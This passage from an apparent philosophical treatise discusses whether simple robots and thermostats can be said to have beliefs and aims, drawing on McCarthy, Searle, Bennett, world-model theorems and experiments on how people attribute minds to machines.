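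The evolutionary rationale does not apply to robots either. An engineer can install a route planner in a machine that cannot learn by trial and error, so we have no reason to expect the "lower" faculty to come first. Anyone with access to the robot can also look inside it to check which faculties it has. Morgan allowed for this kind of evidence in the 1903 edition, adding that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

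### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed a more generous rule. Ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy ascribed each quality separately instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. He refused to answer objections that a machine cannot have one mental quality without having another.

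McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that switches the heating off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, if the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the thermostat believes the room is too cold and switches the heating on. It has no other beliefs, even about whether the heating is on. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

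McCarthy had used this way of talking when his own house became too hot upstairs. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was wrong, and the cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy would still ascribe knowledge to a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut, because this could help whoever had to fix it.

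Premise 2 is most tempting when an engineer has the complete listing of a machine's program and could in principle predict everything by simulating it. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs even then:

- The listing does not reveal what state the program is in now, and the available facts about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
- A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
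- Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- People may find beliefs and goals easier to understand than the listing.
- The designer probably thought in similar terms, so a false belief can be a good starting point for finding a fault.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

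McCarthy illustrates the point with a computer that many people share. The computer does not run one user's program, perhaps because it believes that the user does not want the program run, that the program has just been run, or that the user's quota is used up. An engineer can often test these possibilities while knowing surprisingly little about the code.

McCarthy acknowledges that all six reasons concern the limits of what people can find out and calculate. They give people good grounds to talk about a program's beliefs. A defender of premise 2 can accept this and reply that Nozick's Martians, who can calculate everything, would have no such grounds.

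### Searle's ridicule

The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat made McCarthy's approach absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he mocked the idea that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and dogmatic or superstitious. Searle argued that if thermostats had them, the mind would be everywhere, and artificial intelligence could not hope to explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. He thought people say machines know things because tools extend their users' purposes.

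In his BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) described asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three beliefs, ending with "it's just right in here".

The story is funny but offers no argument, and in 1980 Searle said openly that he had none for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs. He had also overstated McCarthy's claim by extending it to telephones and light switches. McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that the concept of belief is useful only for systems where it best expresses what someone knows about them. For example, someone might tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, which makes good use of ideas the child already has. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though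 nobody needs the system to deal with an empty set or a single object.

McCarthy's own test of legitimacy is a bigger problem for him than Searle's mockery. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a jumper, shut a window or complain, as well as turn up the heating. We can expect only the heating to change if the thermostat "believes" it, so the sentence does not express the same information about both. The two would be closer if Anna's only job were to ring the furnace room whenever a dial fell below 19. But if the comparison has to be that narrow, "believes" adds very little to a description of the thermostat's switch.

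Searle also came close to stating premise 2. He imagined a robot that behaves just like a person, and agreed that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to it while we knew nothing more. We would stop, he wrote, "if we knew independently how to account for its behavior without such assumptions". Yet Searle also held that brain processes cause everything in the mind, so a physiologist might one day account for a person's movements in the same independent way. He would not conclude that people lack beliefs, because he thought that brains have causal powers that produce intentionality and that running a program does not provide those powers. Premise 2 cannot distinguish the person from the robot without this further claim.

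### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett accepts that chemical explanations go deeper than explanations by belief and desire, and can be more precise. He defends explanations by belief and desire because they can bring out a pattern that chemical explanations miss, and he thinks we should not use them when they do not. His defence does not rely on ignorance of the chemistry, on people's freedom to describe things however they like, or on the claim that chemistry cannot explain some movements, which nobody now believes.

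He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food, but a single link between a stimulus and a movement explains everything it does, so saying that it "wants food" adds nothing to the explanation.

An animal warrants the phrase only if the situations in which it acts have nothing in common except that in each it can do something to get food. If the same smell were present every time, the smell would be enough to explain the behaviour. The animal's movements, which might include running, climbing and digging, must also have nothing in common except that they get it food. We can then predict that it "will go after that rabbit somehow", which we could not predict from any single link between stimulus and movement.

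As it stands, this test would exclude any animal that makes mistakes. Bennett therefore requires only that each situation be similar, as far as the animal's senses can tell, to ones in which it could get food, and that the movement would probably have succeeded in those. He gives the example of an animal that catches flies but sometimes takes in a bit of bark blowing past. It may mistake the bark for a fly, or it may only ever think that it is getting something small and dark, in which case it is never wrong. The rest of its behaviour can show which. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores bark at every other opportunity, then flies are its goal and the bark was a mistake.

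### Each episode and the whole class

The unity condition applies to machines as well as animals. Suppose an office robot keeps its battery charged. On Monday it follows an infrared beam to its dock. On Tuesday boxes block the dock, so it pushes a plug into a wall socket. On Wednesday it finds no free socket and asks a passer-by to unplug a lamp. On Thursday the power is off, so it parks in a sunny window with its solar panel raised.

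An engineer could trace each of these episodes from sensors to motors without mentioning wants. The four traces might share little except a low reading on the battery gauge, which, like hunger in a hunting animal, is always present but does not determine what the robot does. The only short description that fits all four episodes and none of the robot's other behaviour is that each one got the battery charged.

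This blocks the simple form of premise 2, because "a full explanation of the robot's behaviour" can mean an explanation of each episode, which needs no wants, or an explanation of why these episodes belong together, which no single mechanical explanation provides. Someone who thinks that the robot wants to stay charged will expect it to look for a vehicle charger when it is in a car park on Friday. A critic's list of the four traces gives no reason to expect this, even though it omits nothing that happened.

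That expectation needs support, since four successes might be a coincidence. Bennett overlooked this problem in his earlier work and later gave two solutions. An animal may have inherited many food-getting mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors, or it may have learned which movements bring food. A robot's designers could take the place of evolution. If they fitted every circuit to keep the battery charged, they may well have provided for car parks too. A robot that learns which actions raise its gauge would also justify the expectation, provided it has come across vehicle chargers before.

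None of this requires the robot to represent charging. Bennett allows that an animal could in theory pass his test with a rigid set of links between stimuli and movements, though he bets that no such animal exists. A robot with fifty separate reflexes, all installed to keep it charged, could therefore justify talk of wanting even though premise 1 is true of it. Premise 1 is false of a robot with a planner that searches for any action leading to a full battery, but the unity condition is the same for both robots.

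Bennett also separates the question of whether a creature believes something from the question of whether beliefs exist as items. The first can have a clear answer even if the noun "belief" misleads people into looking for an object. Fodor would disagree, but on Bennett's view, an engineer who finds no separate belief inside the robot has not shown that it believes nothing.

### Five machines compared

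The table applies the three rules to five machines. McCarthy and Bennett discussed the thermostat themselves, and the other entries follow from their rules and Morgan's.

| Machine | Morgan's canon | McCarthy's rule | Bennett's unity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No belief: a temperature switch explains it | Three beliefs and a goal, but of little use | Fails: one kind of input and one kind of output |
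| Vehicle 2b (crossed wires) | No aim: brightness sets the wheel speeds | "The lamp is on the left" is allowable but adds little to the wiring diagram | Fails: one rule links light to every turn |
| Allen | No reasoning about routes: adding pushes and pulls explains its path | A belief about where its target is, which can be false | Fails, though less clearly: its routes vary, but one method produces them |
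| Robot cricket | No recognition of songs: four simulated neurons explain its preferences | A belief about which side the song is on | Fails: one kind of sound triggers one kind of turn |
| Charging robot | Undecided: each episode has a lower explanation, but its history or design may show a higher process | A goal and many beliefs, useful for prediction and repair | Passes: only getting charged unites its situations and its movements |

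Allen is the most difficult case. When its wheels slip, it stops in the wrong place. "Allen believes it has arrived" summarises the fault well and would lead an engineer to check the wheel sensors, so the description is useful in the way McCarthy recommends. Bennett's condition is harder to meet. Allen goes round boxes, walls and people by many different paths, but it does so by adding pushes and pulls, which also produces its aimless wandering. When it gets stuck, it looks for a new target instead of trying another way to reach the old one, so it is less persistent than an animal that wanted to be in a particular place would be.

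The robot cricket's visual reflex helped it reach the speaker when one wheel ran too fast, but the reflex resists unintended turning whether or not a song is playing. Because the reflex is not specific to reaching songs, it does not count as a second means to that end, and it does not help to show that the robot wants to reach them.

### Sensing, aiming, believing and feeling

The rules disagree less if we consider each kind of mental word separately. Words for sensing and responding, such as "detects" and "tracks", suit all five machines because they require only a state that varies with something and affects what the machine does. The robot cricket literally tracks a song, but saying so does not imply that it enjoys the song or knows what a cricket is.

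Words for aims require more. Bennett grants that a thermostat has the rudiments of an aim, since it does something that produces a certain result and stops when the result is achieved. An ordinary vending machine lacks even that, because nothing it does gets coins into it. "Seeks" and "tries" also suggest that the machine would use other means if the first failed. Only the charging robot clearly meets this standard.

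Words for beliefs are appropriate only if the machine can be wrong. Bennett attributes beliefs and aims together, since in the basic case an animal does something because it wants a result and thinks this is the way to get it. By that standard, the charging robot believes that the socket will supply power. Allen's record of its target can also be wrong, but Allen uses it only to steer towards that target. McCarthy would still call the record a belief, because he thinks a machine can have one belief without having many.

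The rules do not justify words for feelings, such as "afraid" or "in pain", for any of the five. The charging robot can want electricity in Bennett's sense whether or not a low battery feels like anything. McCarthy ascribes qualities one at a time, so saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold does not justify saying that it feels cold. His definition of self-consciousness does not mention feeling. In its most primitive form, it requires only that a machine can almost always observe or control a substantial set of quantities, such as the positions of its joints, so many robot arms would qualify.

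Whether a machine's behaviour is varied enough for it to have aims is a matter of degree. Bennett accepts this but thinks that some things, such as thermostats, "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Steels's Lego robots are a little higher up because they had two ways of securing power, though both relied on attraction to light. We would have more reason to say that a robot wanted power if it had a third method that did not depend on light, but no particular number of methods marks the point where wanting begins.

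The number of ways Allen has of getting round obstacles also depends on how an engineer describes the robot. It has one if the engineer describes it as adding up pushes and pulls, and several if the engineer describes it module by module. Two engineers who agree about all of Allen's wiring could therefore disagree about whether it is trying to get anywhere.

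## Whether successful behaviour shows that a system has a model

So far, checking premise 1 has meant examining a robot's mechanism. Some theorists have tried to prove that this is unnecessary, because anything that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. If they are right, premise 1 is false of every successful robot, including those whose builders never put a model in. But each proof defines "model" differently, and some of the definitions require very little of a system.

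### The good regulator theorem

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, which respond to a changing system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby proved that, under certain conditions, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". They concluded that a brain that regulates survival successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

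Suppose a controller has to keep a hall at 20 degrees. The hall needs both its radiators in cold weather, neither in warm weather, and either one in mild weather. A controller that picks a radiator at random on mild days keeps the hall just as steady as one that always picks the left. Picking at random is an unnecessary complication, so the simplest successful controller has one fixed response to each kind of weather. Having these fixed responses is all that being a model means in this theorem.

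The controller doesn't have to store or predict the weather, and it may not even have to respond to it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state could count as a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem, despite its title, does not cover every good regulator, because it leaves out the coin-tossing controller, which is just as good. The theorem therefore doesn't refute premise 1 if "inner representation" means a stand-in or a map.

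Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a working copy of the process that generates them.

A robot with a faulty wheel illustrates the principle. Suppose the fault turns the robot at 20 degrees a second, and the controller turns it back at four times whatever drift it senses. The robot settles at a drift of 4 degrees a second, because the correction is then 16. The drift can never reach zero, since the controller would then make no correction. A controller that bases its correction on the total drift over time can bring the drift to zero. The total grows until the correction reaches 20 degrees a second, then holds steady. This stored total is a very simple copy of a constant disturbance, and it keeps countering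 the fault when the sensors register no drift.

In this case, success requires a stand-in only because the control has to be perfect. A robot that just needs to reach a loudspeaker can tolerate a few degrees of drift.

### A thermostat with more than one set of beliefs

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem to cover every good regulator, including simple machines like Braitenberg's. They describe a machine with internal states. At each step it acts according to its state, its surroundings change, it receives a sensor reading, and it enters a new state. An observer decides which conditions count as good. The machine is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, conditions stay good forever.

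They proved that whenever this is so, the observer can treat the machine's states as beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs change with each sensor reading in a way a careful reasoner could accept, and they always imply that the machine is meeting its goal.

A simple thermostat has two states, heating and resting. Each minute, heating raises the room's temperature by one degree and resting lets it fall by one. The sensor then reads "low" at 19 degrees or below, which switches the thermostat to heating, or "high" at 20 or above, which switches it to resting. An observer decides that the goal is to stay between 18 and 21 degrees. If the thermostat starts in its heating state at 19 degrees, the room alternates between 20 and 19 forever, and at least two sets of beliefs fit this behaviour.

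| State of the thermostat | Narrow reading: it believes the room is at | Wide reading: it believes the room is at |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 19 | 18, 19 or 20 |
| Resting | 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |

On the narrow reading, the heating thermostat believes that the room is at 19 degrees. Anyone who believed this would expect 20 degrees and a "high" reading a minute later. The "high" reading puts the thermostat into its resting state, which the table pairs with 20 degrees. A reasoner who believed the room was at 20 degrees would then expect 19 degrees and a "low" reading, which leads back to the first row.

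On the wide reading, a reasoner who thought the room was at 18, 19 or 20 when the heating came on would expect 19, 20 or 21 a minute later. "Low" would leave only 19, which is in the list for heating, and "high" would leave 20 or 21, which are both in the list for resting. Starting from rest, the reasoner would expect 18, 19 or 20. "Low" would leave 18 or 19, which are in the list for heating, and "high" would leave 20, which is in the list for resting. The lists can include extra temperatures because Virgo and colleagues let their imaginary reasoner forget information.

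Both readings describe the same machine, room and goal, but the thermostat is certain of the temperature in one and unsure in the other. Some readings fail, such as one in which the thermostat believes "19 or 20" in both states, because heating from 20 would give 21, which is neither. But a reading about the water level in a tank would succeed, as with Dennett's thermostat.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so any beliefs an observer attributes to it can never change, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Many simple robots fall between the two. The observer also has to choose where the machine ends and its surroundings begin, what its goal is, and how it pursues that goal. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the thermostat's mechanism. An engineer can explain the thermostat by its sensor and switch, and then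 attribute beliefs to it, so premise 1 is still true of it.

### Formal versions of the intentional stance

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test that includes probabilities and goals. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the state of the world is hidden from the agent, which receives signals that give clues to it. The agent's actions can change the state and earn rewards. To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, an observer assigns each of the machine's internal states a set of probabilities for the hidden states. After each signal, the machine must move to an internal state whose probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Each action must also be the best available, given those probabilities.

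They illustrate this with a problem Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number, m, between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If m is below 0.1188, the machine takes action 1. Otherwise, it takes action 2.

Suppose m is 0, which on this reading means that the machine is certain of state 2. It takes action 1, which has a 50% chance of moving the world from state 2 to state 1. It then receives a signal that occurs 20% of the time in state 1 and 60% of the time in state 2. The probability of being in state 1 and getting this signal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and for state 2 it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The machine's formula for updating m, 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, also gives 0.25, so reading m as the probability of state 1 passes this check. The machine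 takes action 2 next.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but not correct. The hidden states need not exist outside the observer's mathematics, and the machine never receives the rewards. Few real machines could pass the test, however, because it excludes anything that only approximates Bayes' rule.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only behaviour, not internal states. An observer interprets a system by imagining an environment and an event that counts as success. The interpretation fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. They proved that every system has at least one interpretation that fits. If the system's behaviour involves no chance, there is also an interpretation in which no other behaviour would do as well, because the observer can always suppose that the system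 believes any other action would make success permanently impossible. For example, an observer could interpret a lectern as staying still because it believes that any movement would prevent it from ever succeeding.

The beliefs attributed to a system in such a reading can also depend on its goal. Suppose a system's first step takes it to place X nine times out of ten, where it succeeds at once, and otherwise to place Y. It can't tell where it is or whether it has succeeded. Its next action matters only if it is in Y, so its best policy is to act as though it were certainly there. Someone inferring its beliefs from its actions could conclude that it was sure it was in Y, even though it is in X 90 per cent of the time.

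McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics cannot rank one interpretation of a system above another, whereas Dennett thought that the intentional stance was far more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution lies in the limits on a system's memory and other resources. They also acknowledge that their theory cannot distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

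beim Graben (2018), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, describes a physical case where such a ranking would be useful. Tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field line up into "snakes". A snake that picks up a plastic bead swims about, collects loose spheres and speeds up as it grows, so that it appears to hunt. Physicists can explain all of this with the laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluids. Beim Graben argues that success with the intentional stance is necessary for being a true believer but not sufficient. That seems right for the snakes, and no theorem that finds a reading for every system could supply the missing condition.

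### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues note that an observer might fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, which would not show that the agent had learned anything. They therefore ask instead whether an agent's choices reveal facts about its actual surroundings. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

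Their proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent sees the state of the world completely, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. The agent must accept goals made up of sub-goals in a set order, as well as either-or combinations of these. For every goal up to some depth n (the number of sub-goals in the sequence), the agent's chance of success must fall short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ.

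Suppose an office robot has learned that a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and a researcher wants to recover this number from its choices. The researcher lets the robot choose whether to flash a green or a red lamp before it pushes the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it flashed green and the door opens at most r times, or if it flashed red and the door opens more than r times.

When r is 6, the green option has a 35 per cent chance of success and the red option 65 per cent. When r is 7, green has a 62 per cent chance and red 38 per cent. A robot that always chooses the better option therefore switches from red to green at 7. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door opens on between roughly 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

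If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error obeys:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The goal has a depth of 21, because the robot must flash a lamp and then satisfy two sub-goals for each of the ten pushes, one for pushing and one for the outcome. For a perfect agent, δ is 0 and the formula gives a maximum error of 0.14. If an agent were only half as successful as possible but pursued goals of depth 1,001, the maximum error would be 0.03. An agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals therefore reveals an accurate model even if it often fails.

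Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the proof's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They present the theorem as a challenge to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. It shows that a sufficiently general agent must learn how its world works. But they add that it does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Suppose an enormous table listed the right action for every goal and every history. The researcher could recover the door's 70 per cent from the table's choices even though no entry stood for the door. The information would be tacit, which premise 1 allows. According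 to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is now so broad that people can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

No real robot could store such a table. Cifuentes (2026) notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). A machine of limited size would have to generate its choices from something more compact, and a reusable store of facts about doors is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect inner representations in very general robots, but it is not part of the proof.

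### Agents that the theorem does not cover

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals can be perfect even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. If it wants the door open on the next step and pushing is the action most likely to open it, it will push whether the door opens on 90 per cent of pushes or 10.

Most of the robots that seem to support premise 1 are even further from the theorem's assumptions. Vehicle 2a and the robot cricket respond to what they sense now, and nobody can give them a new goal without rebuilding them. Allen's top layer accepts different targets, but only as places to steer towards. None of them could take up the researcher's offer about the door, so the theorem does not show that they contain models.

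Cifuentes extended the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully see their surroundings. One strange consequence is that an agent's choices can reveal the world's probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. In the proof, an ideal agent only has to choose correctly between the two lamps and can then move at random, since it will eventually reach the door by luck. It may succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that this happens because the goals concern hidden states. If they concerned only what the agent could observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing how the world worked.

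The assumption that an agent is reasonably good at every goal is also demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied agents that consider only the current state and the goal. They proved that unless such an agent is perfect, it will fall short by any given margin on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify only pieces of its model, one transition at a time. An agent that shops online might have learned accurately what happens when it logs in but be wrong about pages it never needs. Outside the certified pieces, the agent's behaviour does not determine the true probabilities. The procedure also checks the agent against a probability the researcher already has, so it confirms that the agent knows particular facts but does not reveal a complete inner picture.

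### Homing ants

Experiments on ants show how behaviour can fit a theory of inner probabilities even when those probabilities don't produce it. A foraging ant keeps track of the direction and distance of its nest, a small hole it can't perceive from more than a few centimetres away. It also remembers what it sees along familiar routes. Webb describes an experiment that she, Wystrach and Mangan published in 2015, in which they moved ants to places where these two cues pointed in different directions.

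Under Bayes' rule, the ant should compromise between the two cues, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose the cues are 40 degrees apart, with a typical error of 10 degrees for the tracked direction and 20 degrees for visual memory. Each cue's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its error, so the tracked direction gets four times as much weight as visual memory. The ant should therefore head 8 degrees away from the tracked direction, towards the direction indicated by visual memory.

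The real ants did compromise, and the weights changed with the length of their outward journey as Bayes' rule predicted. This result fits the idea that ants represent how uncertain they are, but they could have been using the distance home as a substitute for uncertainty. These ants had travelled fairly straight, so that distance was almost the same as the length of the journey.

The researchers separated the two by making some ants run around in a fixed area before release. This should have made the tracked direction less reliable without changing the distance home. These ants chose the same direction as ants that had not done the extra running, which suggests that they were using distance.

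Even this simpler method must produce weights close to the Bayesian ones, which fitted the results much better than weights that rose linearly with distance. Webb thinks evolution probably shaped the ants' rule, because one ant is unlikely to gain enough experience to learn it. In that case the facts about reliability are tacit in the rule, and no state of the ant represents its uncertainty. The ant's record of the nest's location is still a clear stand-in, so premise 1 remains false of the ant. Webb also found that few of the comparable experiments on people had checked for a simpler method of this kind.

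### Decoding trained networks

In a trained neural network, researchers can look for representations directly. They record the network's internal activity along with the true state of its surroundings, then train a second program, called a probe, to predict that state from the activity. If a probe could predict from a robot controller's activity whether a cup was to the left or right of a tray, the activity would at least vary with the cup's position. To test whether the controller used this information, the researchers would alter the activity to change the probe's output from "left" to "right", then observe where the arm moved.

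Richens and colleagues describe research that uses this method, including 2022 work by Li and colleagues, who decoded the positions on a game board, and 2025 work by Bush and colleagues. They cite the 2025 work as a sign that agents can learn to plan without their designers giving them a model. When researchers alter the decoded states, the network's choices change as though the world itself had changed. This is much stronger evidence against premise 1 than a theorem about behaviour, because it identifies a particular inner state and shows that the state guides what the system does.

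Decoding can also find knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour, as when an agent has an accurate model but plans badly. Its main weakness is that researchers usually decide in advance which states to look for. Richens and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Altering the activity helps, because if the model were only in the probe, there would be no reason to expect the agent's choices to change in the right way.

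The robot cricket's idle neuron shows why that extra step is necessary, because a probe could have read the robot's song preferences from the neuron even though it did not cause them. For a robot controller, the most convincing test would be to alter the decoded position of a cup while the cup was out of sight. If the arm then reached for the altered position, the decoded state would be a stand-in for the cup, and premise 1 would be false of that robot even if nobody had designed it to use stand-ins.

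## What people attribute to simple robots

Most people who deal with a robot judge it by how it looks and moves and by what others tell them about it, without ever seeing its wiring or recording the activity in its network. Psychologists and philosophers have studied such judgements since the 1940s. Their results matter to the argument against robot minds because its premises use ordinary words, such as "understand" and "feel", whose meaning depends partly on how people use them.

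### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They cut the shapes from cardboard and shifted them slightly between exposures. Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story.

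A second group of 36 answered questions about the shapes as if they were people, and gave very similar answers. All but one used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, so the order and direction of the movements must have shaped what the second group saw.

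Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own summary because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. The mental description was therefore useful, as Dennett would expect, even though the cardboard shapes had no desires and any purpose in their movements came from the people who moved them. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a scene produce which interpretation, and did not test whether their viewers were right.

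### Jimmy and the red box

Jimmy is an imaginary robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) used it to test whether people without philosophical training think about experience as philosophers do. In one story, Jimmy picks out a red box from boxes of three colours and puts it in front of a door. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy does not try to move it again. Some participants read the same stories about Timmy, a normal undergraduate. Participants rated whether Jimmy or Timmy saw red, or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 meaning "not sure". The table gives the average ratings.

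| Participants | Timmy saw red | Timmy felt pain | Jimmy saw red | Jimmy felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 without philosophical training | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| 372 with philosophical training | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

Sytsma and Machery found that lay people tended to say that the robot Jimmy saw red but to deny that it felt pain, whereas philosophers tended to deny both. The philosophers also rated seeing red higher than feeling pain, but by about 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for lay people. Philosophers often say it is obvious from one's own case that seeing red and feeling pain are both felt experiences. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if this were obvious, lay people would treat the two states alike.

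Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports that a project to repeat 40 experiments in philosophy again found that lay people were more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. In 2019 Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether the robot was "experiencing" red or pain, and lay people again accepted that it was experiencing red but were reluctant to say it was experiencing pain.

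People also seem to separate belief from feeling. Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which participants considered a robot that acted exactly like a human. They would say that it believed triangles have three sides, but they resisted saying that it had feelings.

### Why red but not pain

Sytsma and Machery proposed that lay people sort mental states by whether they feel good or bad. Pain, for example, feels bad, while seeing red is neutral. Anger fitted this proposal, since lay people gave the robot Jimmy an average of only 3.06 for it. Smells fitted less well. Jimmy scored 5.31 for smelling isoamyl acetate, a chemical unfamiliar to most people, but only 4.11 for banana and 4.15 for vomit. The chemical may have scored higher because its unfamiliar name suggests neither pleasure nor disgust. But if unpleasantness makes people reluctant to attribute an experience to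 a robot, one might expect vomit to score well below banana.

Sytsma now doubts this explanation and favours another, which Wyrwa calls the naive view. On this view, lay people think that colours belong to objects and pains to damaged parts of the body, whether or not anyone notices them. They might therefore think that a camera is enough for a robot to see the red already on the box, but may doubt that a metal arm can have a pain in it.

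Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols offer a third explanation. They think that faces, responsive behaviour and certain kinds of movement trigger a fast, automatic process that inclines people to ascribe many kinds of mental states. Slower reflection can override this inclination, because everybody has heard that robots have no feelings. This would explain why people readily attribute anger to a triangle but deny pain to Jimmy after reading about it at leisure. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma replies that what people have heard concerns pain and emotion, not sight, so reflection would give them no reason to deny that Jimmy sees. In one test, Sytsma and Machery made the print hard to read so that readers had to slow down, and most still said that Jimmy saw the colour.

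Lay people might also say that Jimmy "saw red" only because they had no other way to say that it detected the colour. Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by letting people tick any statements that seemed right on a list that included "detected green" and "located the green box". Only 7 of 25 ticked "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 ticked the same statement about Timmy. Sytsma suspected a fault in the list, because only half the participants agreed that Timmy had detected green, even though he had just picked out the green box. Sytsma gave almost the same list to 90 new participants, and 42 per cent of those who read about Jimmy said it saw blue. When Sytsma changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half agreed.

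These changes weaken the objection but do not remove it, because someone who ticks both "detected" and "saw" may still mean the same thing by the two words. Wyrwa adds that seeing red and feeling pain have much in common besides being felt. Both are automatic, for example, and both carry information about the world that may matter for survival. These two examples therefore cannot show whether lay people have a general concept of felt experience, and a proper test would also cover thoughts, imagination and other states. Peressini's more basic doubt, in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, is that asking whether a robot sees red may make sense only to people who already think robots can experience things.

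### Photographs of a humanoid robot

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) studied explanations of behaviour instead of single mental states. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 sequences of three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Each sequence had a slider below it, with a mechanical explanation at one end and a mental one at the other. In one sequence, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. Participants could move the slider towards "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" or "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball".

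On a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), the average score was 40.73. Averages for individual sequences ranged from about 10 to 78, so scores depended heavily on the situation. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it. Age, gender and education made no significant difference.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards iCub, partly because the average score was significantly above 0. This is very weak evidence, because the slider started at 50 and a participant who never moved it would also have scored above 0. The high scores for particular sequences are better evidence. It is also hard to tell whether the average of 41 is high, because there is no comparable score for sequences showing a person. When the researchers tried the same task with a human in the photographs,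 participants found it strange, because people don't normally explain a person's movements by the calibration of motors.

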